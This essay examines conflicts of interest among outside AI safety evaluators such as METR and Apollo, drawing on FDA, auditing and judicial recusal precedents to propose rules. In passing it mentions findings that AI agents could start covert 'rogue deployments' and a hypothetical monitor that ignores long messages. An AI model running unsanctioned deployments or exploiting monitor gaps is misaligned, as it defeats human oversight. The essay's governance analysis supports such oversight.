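When a committee votes on a drug, the sponsor and its competitors often want opposite results, so a member's ties to both may cancel out. AI developers likewise want opposite results when an evaluator ranks their models by safety. But they may well want the same result when the question is whether AI agents in general are under control, or whether the industry needs stricter rules. An evaluator with ties to every developer might treat them all equally and still be too lenient with all of them. Similarly, Lurie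 and colleagues suggest that ties to any drug company go with a friendly view of the industry.

### Selection and expertise

A correlation between ties and votes doesn't prove that the ties changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to invite doctors who already admire its drug onto its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for the drug anyway. The verdict is lenient either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If payment changes minds, someone other than the developer should pay the reviewers. If developers pick reviewers who already agree with them, someone else should do the picking, because changing who pays would leave the same friendly reviewers in place.

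Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts were linked to committee members' votes. The evidence on public speakers at the meetings was consistent. Those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying favourably. Some of this gap is probably due to selection, because companies bring in people who like their products. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting.

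The FDA, by contrast, checks committee members' finances before each meeting, and members with a disqualifying interest need a waiver to take part. Studies of their votes therefore cover only members who were cleared, and may understate how much unscreened ties would affect votes. In terms of screening, an AI evaluator chosen by the developer is more like a public speaker than a committee member.

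These studies also count votes for approval, and a vote for approval may be correct. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, estimated advisers' skill and bias separately. Advisers with industry ties were more likely to vote for a drug, but they were also more skilled, and removing the ties had only a small effect on the chance of a favourable vote. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak lean towards approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant lean against approval under a broader one. They also report that when Congress in effect excluded conflicted advisers, the average expertise of committees fell sharply and votes for approval went up.

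### Unconscious bias in auditors

Publicly traded companies in the United States must hire and pay outside auditors to check their accounts, which makes auditors a closer parallel to paid AI evaluators than FDA advisers are. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argued that the main problem was unconscious bias and that fraud distracted from it. They gave 139 auditors five short accounting cases to judge, according to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*. The auditors worked full-time for one of the Big Four accounting firms. They were much more likely to approve a hypothetical company's questionable accounting if told the company was their client, according to the news report *Harvard Professor* (2002).

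This experiment avoids one weakness of the FDA studies, because the researchers decided who counted as a client, so clients couldn't have picked friendly auditors. It suggests that even an imaginary relationship can sway a professional, since no real fee depended on the answer. But the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real audit, where auditors have more time, colleagues who check their work and a risk of being sued.

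Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that pressure to please the client builds up gradually and that most auditors don't realise it has slanted their conclusions. They call this process "moral seduction". They draw on several psychological findings that also apply to AI evaluation.

People who want to reach a conclusion accept the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. Suppose an evaluator would rather find that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. If the model fails a test, she records the result, but if it passes, she asks whether the questions had leaked into its training data and whether a real criminal could have used the answers. Both questions are sensible, but she asks them only when she dislikes the result.

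People are also more willing to approve a biased proposal someone else has made than to make one themselves. An auditor starts from accounts the client drew up, and a reviewer of a safety case starts from an argument the developer wrote. A reviewer could guard against this by writing down her own estimate of the risk before reading the developer's.

Small concessions can lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year and excuses something slightly worse in the second, to avoid admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year he is helping with a cover-up. Developers also publish safety reports at intervals, and a reviewer who accepted a weak argument last time will find it awkward to reject a similar one now.

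A large audit firm may be able to lose any one client without much harm, but a partner's career can depend on keeping that client happy. The same could be true at Faculty, where losing the Anthropic account might hurt the people who run it even if it did not hurt Accenture as a whole.

If the bias is unconscious, sincere denials are weak evidence against it. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on whether auditors should also sell consulting services to the companies they audit. An accountants' representative told the commission, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". Lobbyists pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that proving this would be nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. There would be no incriminating memo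 to find, because the auditors had not set out to deceive anyone.

This is a good reply, but it means that evidence has to come from comparing many audits, and those comparisons conflict. Some researchers found that high consulting fees made auditors more lenient, while others disputed this. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, described in a later section, has since tested a different arrangement. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an earlier paper by Bazerman and co-authors, went further and called impartiality impossible while the client hires and pays the auditor. The evidence supports the weaker claim that such auditors tend to favour the client, by an unknown amount.

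### When disclosure makes advice worse

According to Martin's summary, the 2002 article on auditors predicted that disclosing a conflict of interest could backfire. Disclosure is meant to let readers allow for the conflict, but the article argued that people can't work out how far to adjust and that auditors might become more biased once they had disclosed.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published an experiment in 2005 on disclosing conflicts of interest. One person estimated the value of a jar of coins from a distance, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who gained from a high estimate exaggerated more when the estimators were told about this incentive. The estimators trusted the advice less, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate than when they didn't know about the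 conflict. Advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate to someone who has been warned, or may exaggerate to offset the distrust they expect.

Later results vary. The same three researchers found harmful effects again in 2011, but Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found in an experiment that disclosing an advisor's interests neither hurt nor helped.

AI evaluation also differs from the coin experiment in ways that should make disclosure safer. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas an evaluator like METR publishes repeatedly for experts who can criticise its methods and sometimes rerun its tests. So disclosure may well make AI evaluators more careful. But a reader who learns that Anthropic gave METR free computing still doesn't know how far to adjust for it, just as the estimators didn't know how far to adjust for their advisers' conflicts.

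### METR's record

The most direct evidence about AI evaluators comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies drop out silently, was fairly reluctant to object to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

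This shows that the relationships changed the report, but not by how much, or that they changed its conclusions. Any good editor cuts weak and irrelevant claims. The omissions would amount to bias if METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak, which nobody outside METR can check. The option to leave silently is a bigger worry, because a company that expected an embarrassing result could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. Still, METR stood by its conclusions, which weren't especially comforting. It found that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not ones that would be hard to shut down.

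METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. In November, METR found it plausible that newer models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

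These findings are evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. In May it did so because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field, made up for the weak survey. METR had also agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low.

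METR may have agreed each time because the risk really was low, but these are also the judgements where we should expect any bias to appear. Telling Anthropic that its survey was poor embarrasses the company a little, while telling it that a model is too dangerous to use could cost it a great deal of money. METR could therefore be severe about Anthropic's arguments and lenient about its conclusions without noticing.

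Counting favourable and adverse findings doesn't solve the problem, because we don't know how many adverse findings METR should have made. Suppose one evaluator criticises three of the ten safety reports she reviews, and another criticises two of his ten. If six of her reports had serious flaws and only two of his did, she missed half of the flawed reports and he caught all of them, even though she looks tougher by the count.

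To measure the bias, someone would have to give the same evidence to reviewers with and without ties and compare their verdicts. If the effect were as large as Pham-Kanter's average for exclusive ties, raising favourable verdicts from 50% to 60%, a study would need nearly 400 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect as large as the one for advisory boards would take only about 30 per group. METR has published far fewer reviews than that, and none comes with a verdict on the same evidence from a reviewer without ties. But developers could send old safety cases with planted flaws to a few dozen reviewers of each kind, enough to reveal a large bias.

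## When should a conflicted reviewer step aside, and what if no one else is qualified?

Courts can't measure a judge's bias any better than we can measure an evaluator's, so they base their recusal rules on facts that outsiders can check, such as what a judge owns, whom she has worked for and who put her on the case. These rules protect people whose liberty or property is at stake, whereas an AI evaluator's report usually binds nobody. But the reason for the rules applies to safety reviews too. People who rely on a verdict can't see how the reviewer weighed the evidence, so they need to know that she had no strong reason to weigh it unfairly.

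### Financial stakes

In the 1920s, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of about 1,100 people, tried people accused of possessing alcohol. On top of his salary, he received court costs, but only if he convicted. These came to $12 for convicting a man named Tumey and almost $700 over seven months. The village also kept half of the fines. When most voters signed a petition against the court, the mayor replied that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

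In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that some mayors would ignore $12, but it ruled out any procedure that offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to treat the defendant unfairly. Because the test concerns the average person in that position, a judge can fail it without anyone accusing him of dishonesty. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court extended this reasoning to a mayor who kept none of the money, because he was responsible for the finances of the town that received it. Similarly, an AI evaluator who owns no shares in the developer might be tempted if her employer needs the developer's contract.

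Federal judges face a stricter rule under the U.S. Code's *28 USC 455* (2014 text). A judge must withdraw whenever people might reasonably question his impartiality, and also in several listed situations, such as when he, his spouse or a minor child living with them has a financial interest in a party. A single share counts, although PolicyRisk's *Title 28, §455* notes an exception for most holdings through mutual funds. The law used to cover only a "substantial interest", but according to a document in the Ford Library, Congress removed that phrase because it had caused differing interpretations and a lot of misunderstanding.

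Strict rules sometimes remove judges for no good reason. *Judicial Disqualification*, a law review note, describes an antitrust case about cement in which a judge had to leave because of a relative's trivial financial interest, even though the reviewing court saw no factual reason to doubt him. Congress later softened the rule. According to PolicyRisk, a judge who has spent substantial time on a case and then discovers a minor interest can now stay if he gives it up. Strict rules can also leave room for disagreement. Schlam Stone (2003) reports that the same appeals court decided two cases about judges who owned stock and required recusal in only one.

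A fixed rule against owning shares in the developer still suits AI review, because it is easy to check and nobody has to judge how large a stake is too large. It should also cover shares in rival developers, which might rise if a reviewer delays a release. Small stakes held through index funds could be exempt. The main difficulty is that current and former employees of a private developer often can't sell their shares when they want to.

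### What a fair-minded observer would think

Many conflicts of interest don't involve owning shares. English courts judge these by a test from *Porter v Magill* (2001). John Magill, an auditor, was investigating whether Westminster City Council had sold homes to win votes. He announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, where a security guard appeared to be protecting a stack of ring binders beside him. Two of the accused argued that he had already made up his mind.

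The House of Lords asked whether a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". It decided that Magill had made an error of judgement by promoting himself but hadn't shown bias. He had stressed that the findings were provisional, and he later cleared three people he had provisionally blamed.

The observer has to know the facts because first impressions can mislead. Someone who learns only that an evaluator used to work at OpenAI may expect her to be too kind to the company. If he then learns that she resigned in protest, he may worry that she will be too harsh.

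The test comes from *In the Matter of Medicaments and Related Classes of Goods* (2000), a Court of Appeal decision in a dispute over medicine prices. Penelope Rowlatt, an economist, sat on the three-member trial court. During the trial she applied for a job at a consultancy supplying expert evidence for one side. The Court of Appeal ruled that she had to step down.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR could still answer "no" to AEF-1's question about conflicting employment, because it covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. The tie is similar to Rowlatt's but closer in one way, because the possible employer was the company under review. METR disclosed the talks, which counts in its favour, but a fair-minded observer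 would probably still see a real possibility of bias in the evaluator's judgement. How much this matters for the assessment depends on how much the evaluator contributed to its conclusions.

Past work together can also create a conflict of interest. *Lawal v Northern Spirit* (2003) concerned barristers who sat as part-time judges with lay members of an employment tribunal and later argued cases before the same people. The tribunal saw no real possibility of bias, but the House of Lords disagreed and said the practice should stop. Cooper (2007), in *When not to sit*, raises the same concern about tribunal members who appear as witnesses before their colleagues. AI evaluation is such a small field that a rule against reviewing anyone you have ever worked with would be unworkable, but a rule limited to close and recent collaborators would be reasonable.

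Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, argues that the fair-minded observer is often an illusion and that judges attribute their own opinions to him. METR could make the same mistake when it follows its policy of imagining how a reasonable outsider would react. It could reduce this risk by describing the possible conflict of interest, without names, to a few people outside the field and asking whether it would bother them.

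### When a party helps to choose the judge

American courts have also dealt with judges who owe their place on a case to one side. In 2002, a West Virginia jury ordered the coal company A. T. Massey to pay Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million for fraud and other wrongs. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, knew the case would probably go to the state's highest court. Voters elect that court's judges, and Blankenship spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with 53% of the vote, refused to recuse himself and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

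The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) that Benjamin should have stepped aside. It found "a serious risk of actual bias" because someone with a stake in the case had disproportionately influenced who would judge it. The court didn't find that Benjamin was actually biased or had made a deal. The timing also mattered, since Blankenship could foresee that the new judge would hear Massey's appeal.

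AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators directly, which gives them more influence than Blankenship had. A chosen evaluator's report can still have value, because readers know who chose METR, for example, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. But the argument in *Caperton* becomes much stronger if a law or contract makes a model's sale depend on the evaluator's verdict.

The three tests pick out different problems:

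| Test | What the court asks | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial interest | Does the judge own part of a party? | A reviewer holds the developer's stock options |
| Fair-minded observer | Would an informed outsider see a real possibility of bias? | A reviewer is negotiating for a job at the developer |
| Serious risk of actual bias | Would an average judge in this position be too likely to be biased? | A developer gets an ally onto a review board just before the board considers its model |

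The third test is the hardest to meet because it sets the minimum that the US Constitution requires. The court stressed that the facts in *Caperton* were extreme and that states can set stricter standards. AI review bodies can replace a reviewer much more easily than a court can restart a trial, so they have little reason to require such extreme facts before a reviewer steps aside.

### Campaigners and competitors

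A conflict needn't involve money. In November 1998, the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, was not immune from legal process. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue for his extradition. One of the majority, Lord Hoffmann, was an unpaid director and chairman of a charity closely linked to Amnesty, and nobody had disclosed this to Pinochet's lawyers. A new House of Lords panel set the ruling aside and gave its reasons in *Ex parte Pinochet Ugarte (No. 2)* (1999). According to Statewatch, the panel held that the directorship automatically disqualified Hoffmann under the principle that nobody may judge his own cause.

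The new panel held that Hoffmann was disqualified by his formal role in an organisation allied with one side. It did not object to his views on torture. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks AI development should stop can review a model, as long as evidence could change her verdict. But she shouldn't vote on the model's release if she sits on the board of a group campaigning against it, even if the position is unpaid. The same goes for a director of an industry lobby campaigning for the release.

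Competitors have conflicts of interest too. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), which the judgment in *Caperton* summarises, the Supreme Court stopped a state board of optometrists from hearing a case against rival optometrists, because the board's members stood to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position when they test each other's models. Their test results can still be useful, since others can rerun the tests. But OpenAI's staff shouldn't vote on whether Anthropic may release a model, because OpenAI might gain customers from a delay, and its staff might also be too lenient in the hope that Anthropic would return the favour.

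### How one conflicted member can taint a panel

In the 1980s, Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's chief prosecutor, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, Castille refused to recuse himself from Williams's case, and his court reinstated the death sentence. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court overturned that decision, ruling that it didn't matter whether Castille's vote had been decisive. Judges deliberate in private and try to persuade each other, so a biased judge may have won over the colleagues whose votes made his own unnecessary.

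The English Court of Appeal also made Rowlatt's two colleagues stand down, because she had presumably discussed the economic evidence with them by the time she applied for the job.

The recounts in the FDA studies can therefore understate the conflicted advisers' influence, because removing those advisers' votes leaves in place any other votes they swayed during the discussion.

If an AI safety panel discovers a conflict late, starting again would be safest, but it could waste months of work by people with rare skills. A panel can limit the damage by having each member write down a verdict and reasons before any discussion. If one member later turns out to own shares in the company being assessed, someone can compare the others' original verdicts with their later ones to check whether they moved towards hers. This doesn't help if she also chose the evidence that everyone read.

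A full rehearing can also cure the problem. In *Porter v Magill*, the accused complained that Magill had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge. The House of Lords accepted that the complaint had some force, but held that their right to a fair hearing was protected because a court had since reheard the whole case and could replace his decision with its own. A second reviewer could do the same for a doubtful safety review, but only if she saw all the evidence that the first reviewer saw, not just the redacted report.

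### Who rules on recusal

Judges often rule on their own recusal, and both Magill and Benjamin show what can go wrong. Magill's written reasons for staying on were largely assurances that he was fair, and the House of Lords agreed with a lower judge that these deserved no weight. Benjamin refused three requests to step aside. As acting chief justice, he chose the replacements for two other judges who had withdrawn, and one of the replacements then joined him in another 3–2 ruling for Massey.

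The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out, without questioning Benjamin's sincerity, that a judge can misread his own motives and that others can't easily check his private examination of them. The research on auditors' unconscious bias supports this.

Colleagues are only slightly better placed than the reviewer to judge whether he or she should step aside. One of Benjamin's fellow judges urged him to withdraw, and he declined. Reviewers at the same organisation may also share the tie, or be reluctant to embarrass a friend. American litigants can instead ask a higher court to remove a judge before the trial. A federal appeals court said, in a ruling published by Justia, that this was the only way to correct a wrongful refusal to withdraw over an appearance of bias, partly because it prevents harm to public confidence.

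The main objection to letting outsiders decide is that parties will use challenges as a tactic. Justice Scalia warned in his *Caperton* dissent that the ruling would give lawyers another maneuver. The majority replied that its earlier decisions on recusal hadn't produced a flood of requests. That is only modestly reassuring, because those decisions also concerned extreme facts.

The West Virginia case shows how a challenge can remove a critic. One judge stepped aside because photographs had surfaced of him holidaying with Blankenship on the French Riviera. Another stepped aside at Massey's request, apparently because he had publicly criticised Blankenship's role in the election. Both withdrawals may have been right, but the second should worry AI evaluators. A developer that wants to release a model could gain a lot by removing the strictest reviewer, though little by delaying the review.

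An AI review body could guard against this by having someone with no tie to the developer or the reviewer decide challenges quickly and publish the reasons. Developers should have to raise known objections before the review begins, so they can't wait to see which way it is going. Earlier criticism of the developer shouldn't count as a conflict unless it shows the reviewer won't change her mind.

### When every judge has a conflict

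Under the rule of necessity, a conflicted judge may hear a case that would otherwise have no judge. The US Supreme Court relied on this rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges challenged laws that had cancelled their pay rises. Every federal judge, including the members of the Supreme Court, had an interest in the outcome. The court ruled partly in the judges' favour. It traced the rule back to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case to which he was a party.

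In its guide to disqualification, the Federal Judicial Center discusses this rule alongside a judge's duty to decide cases. But the exception is narrow. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that necessity could not excuse the mayor, because other officials with no such stake could have tried the case.

AI review bodies should rarely need the rule of necessity, which lets a conflicted judge hear a case when no one else can. Courts need it because litigants have a right to a decision, but developers have no comparable right to a prompt favourable verdict. If a developer can't release a model without such a verdict, the model can stay unreleased while the review body looks for a better reviewer.

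The argument for necessity is stronger when review is voluntary, as it mostly is now. If the only competent evaluator withdraws, the developer may release the model with no outside check. A conflicted review is probably better than that, provided readers know about the conflict and don't treat the review as independent.

### Waivers

American law also lets officials weigh expertise against independence before a conflicted person takes part. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a federal employee can commit a crime by working on a matter that would affect her own finances, or those of a company she is negotiating with for a job. But once she discloses the interest, the official who appointed her can waive the ban in writing if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect her work. For members of advisory committees, such as the FDA's, the official can instead certify that the need for their services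 outweighs the potential conflict.

Judges have less freedom to stay on a case despite a conflict. According to PolicyRisk, they can't accept a waiver of the listed grounds for disqualification, such as owning shares in a company that is a party to the case. The parties can waive a general appearance of bias, but only after the judge has fully disclosed the reason for it on the record.

In court, consent can excuse a judge's conflict of interest because the people who give it are the ones the judge's bias might harm. In AI safety, most of the people who might be harmed aren't asked. Anthropic and an evaluator might both be happy to overlook the evaluator's shares in Anthropic, but the public would bear the risk of a lenient verdict. A developer's consent should therefore not excuse a conflict that favours the developer.

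A useful waiver would state how large the conflicted reviewer's interest is, who else the review body approached, why they were unsuitable, and exactly what the conflicted reviewer may do. Publishing it before the review would let other experts come forward. Without requirements like these, waivers can become routine.

### Advising without voting

A conflicted expert can also contribute without voting. Bak-Coleman describes the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Ties to companies that make competing products also count.

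This keeps the expert's knowledge and removes her vote, but it leaves her free to persuade the others, which is what worried the court in *Williams*. An AI panel could go further by treating her as a witness. She would answer the panel's questions in writing or in a recorded session and leave before the panel deliberates. The voting members could then check her factual claims with someone else.

The arrangement works best when others can verify what she contributes. For example, the panel can test her claim that a monitoring system ignores messages above a certain length. But if she says that this flaw doesn't matter much in practice, the panel has to rely on her judgement, which makes her shares a much bigger problem.

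### How scarce are unconflicted experts?

The case for leniency is that strict rules exclude the people who know most, and the FDA studies that measured advisers' expertise give this some support. But organisations may exaggerate how hard it is to find anyone else. *Prevalence of financial conflicts of interest among panel members producing clinical practice guidelines* (Neuman and colleagues, 2011) examined 14 American and Canadian guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol. Of the 288 panel members, 52% had financial conflicts, but the share was 16% on government-sponsored panels and 69% on the others. Governments could apparently find unconflicted doctors for the same subjects, although the study didn't measure whether those doctors were as expert.

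AI has a smaller pool of qualified reviewers without conflicts than medicine does. Thousands of doctors treat diabetes without working for a drug company, whereas most people who have trained a frontier model did so at one of a handful of developers, which often pay their staff partly in shares. Nobody seems to have published a count of qualified AI reviewers without a conflict.

The scarcity of qualified reviewers without conflicts probably varies a lot between tasks. A virologist can judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon without having worked at an AI company, and a statistician can spot a bad survey. Outsiders who understand how a particular developer trains its models are much harder to find. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some expertise should subcontract or form consortia. This would let a review body bring in a conflicted specialist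 for one narrow question and use unconflicted people for the rest.

A skilled reviewer with a conflict of interest can still report more flaws than a less skilled reviewer without one. Suppose a specialist who owns shares in the developer notices 90% of the serious flaws in safety cases, and an unconflicted generalist notices 60%. If the specialist explains away a fifth of the flaws she notices, she still reports 72%. She does worse than the generalist only if she explains away more than a third. But outsiders can estimate her skill from her past work much more easily than they can estimate how many flaws she explains away. If she passes everything she notices to the generalist, who then decides what matters, the review might get most of the benefit of her skill with less of her bias.

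### A specialist with unsold shares

Suppose a panel has to judge whether a developer can reliably monitor its AI agents. Dunn left the developer a year ago, and she understands this kind of monitoring better than anyone else the panel can find. She still owns $1 million of the company's shares, which she can't sell until the company next lets former staff sell. An adverse verdict that cut the share price by 3% would cost her $30,000.

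Her shares would disqualify a federal judge, and a fair-minded observer would surely see a real possibility of bias. The panel has several options:

| Option | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn withdraws completely | No influence from her shares | The panel may miss flaws that only she would notice |
| Dunn sells her shares first | She no longer gains from a favourable verdict | The sale may take months, and loyalty to old colleagues may remain |
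| Dunn votes under a waiver | The panel keeps all her expertise | She still stands to lose $30,000 |
| Dunn gives evidence but doesn't vote | The panel can use her knowledge and check her claims | She may play down a flaw that nobody else would notice |
| Dunn votes under the rule of necessity | A verdict is possible even if nobody else is competent | Readers get a verdict from someone with a large stake |
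| A second team repeats the review | Others can correct her mistakes | The team needs the same access and enough expertise |

If the panel can wait, Dunn should sell her shares. Whether she could then vote depends on what she did at the company. If she didn't work on the monitoring system, a year may be a long enough cooling-off period. If she helped build it, she would be judging her own work, as Castille did. Selling her shares wouldn't change that, so she should only be a witness.

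If the panel can't wait, she should give evidence without voting. Necessity wouldn't justify giving her a vote, because the panel can get most of what it needs by questioning her. The waiver allowing her to give evidence should disclose the $1 million and list the other specialists the panel approached. Someone outside both the panel and the developer should approve the waiver.

The panel should also ask Dunn to list every weakness she knows of before she says how serious they are. It could then give the list, without her name or opinions, to specialists from other developers, who have conflicts of their own but no reason to protect this company's share price. If they think a flaw is serious and Dunn thinks it trivial, the voting members will know to examine it more closely.

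## What conflict rules bind AI evaluators now?

Most of the rules on outside evaluators' conflicts of interest are voluntary. Evaluators wrote them, apply them to their own work and publish the results. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that evaluators had no uniform rules, although they faced potential conflicts and had much less power than the companies they were assessing. The voluntary rules still matter because developers can write them into contracts, and legislators looking for a model will probably start with them.

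### What AEF-1 asks

The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum released it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *Careers* page says that METR contributed to the standard. Transluce, METR and SecureBio have since used AEF-1. Professions often begin by writing their own rules, but organisations that do so have an obvious reason to leave out any rule they would break.

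Under AEF-1, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Other ties are not barred outright, but the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation and fill in a checklist of more specific questions. One question is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The standard also covers stakes that the developer or a competitor holds in the evaluator, and shares held directly by a staff member's spouse or equivalent partner.

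An evaluator must disclose its conflicts of interest, but it can apparently report a serious one and still meet this condition. The ban on control by the developer is stricter but narrow, because a developer that provides a third of an evaluator's income could have a lot of influence over it without controlling it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, goes further for evaluators who work inside developers. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, pay them anything that depends on their findings, or have other business ties with them. The letter binds nobody, including the people who signed it in their personal capacity. It says conditions like these should be increasingly "standardized, codified, and enforced", which implies that they aren't yet.

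### The policies of METR and Apollo Research

METR's own policy covers more kinds of tie than AEF-1 because it uses a general test rather than a list. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. An old consulting job or a sister's shares could count. The test also applies to all the ties together, which is sensible because five small ties to one developer could worry an outsider even if none would alone.

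METR says that it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. METR therefore decides both whether a tie matters and whether its precautions have dealt with it. If a report mentions no conflict, a reader can't tell whether there was none or METR thought it had mitigated it. METR could fix this with little effort by also publishing the conflicts it has mitigated and how it did so, without naming the staff.

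Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation to recuse themselves. Apollo believes developers should pay evaluators fairly for their work, but it won't accept pay that depends on the outcome.

Apollo and METR guard against different problems. Apollo's rule keeps a shareholder off the team, but it doesn't address Apollo's own wish to keep a paying client. METR removes that temptation by refusing fees, though this doesn't restrict what an individual evaluator owns. An organisation could adopt both rules, but refusing fees is much harder without generous donors.

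### A ban on equity for lead auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. They also propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standardising audit terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

The restriction to direct equity will make more sense as developers list on the stock market. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, in what could be the largest share offering ever. Once index funds own a company, a ban on indirect holdings would exclude almost anyone with a pension. But an auditor could own a large stake in a venture fund that has put most of its money into one developer, and that indirect holding could be worth more to her than her salary. A rule could exempt diversified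 funds and treat concentrated ones like shares.

Limiting the ban to lead auditors is harder to defend. The lead signs the report, but a junior colleague may have chosen the test questions or decided that a worrying result came from a software bug. The lead's lack of shares doesn't help if she never hears about that result. The limit has a practical reason. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some qualified people will come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. Those people could still answer questions as witnesses, like Dunn in the previous section, without running tests or writing conclusions.

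### Testing the checklist

After Bak-Coleman questioned the evaluators' independence in November 2026, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum pointed him to AEF-1. On 3 December he complained that the document runs to about 19 pages and cites almost nothing from outside AI, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers conflicts of interest in about a page. His objection to the length is weak, because AEF-1 sets conditions for a whole evaluation and not only for conflicts. His objection that it ignores decades of work on conflicts in medicine is stronger, because medical journals have already closed some of the gaps he finds in AEF-1.

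Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a made-up example. A brother and sister start an AI company, and their father invests. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with enough equity to replace what he gave away. He also worries that he would lose future invitations if his report were unflattering. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

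AEF-1's questions don't cover these ties, but its general condition still requires evaluators to disclose them if they are relevant conflicts. The gaps in the questions matter a great deal if bias is mostly unconscious, as the research on auditors suggests. Someone who sincerely believes that his sister's job offer hasn't affected him may not think it relevant, but he would find it much harder to answer "no" to a direct question about job offers.

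### Past jobs and job offers

AEF-1's question about employment is in the present tense. Bak-Coleman gives three cases in which this made a difference:

- One METR staff member had left OpenAI before receiving credit for work on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI and three other developers. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
- One researcher had advised OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI, and OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-4o model lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.
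- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, as the previous section described.

The usual remedy for the first two is a look-back period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. Bak-Coleman's source for the METR employee's move dates from September 2025, about eight months before METR published the risk report, so a one-year look-back would probably have covered it. One year could well have missed the consultant, because GPT-4o came out in 2024, but four years would have covered both.

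Neither case seems very serious. The consultant's work for OpenAI concerned persuasion, and the later report was about mental health, so he was probably not reviewing his own work. For the METR employee, it matters more whether he still owned OpenAI shares and which parts of the assessment he worked on, and evaluators could answer those questions in a sentence or two. A long look-back period should mostly lead to disclosure, because excluding everyone who worked for a developer in the past four years would remove many of the people who know how developers operate.

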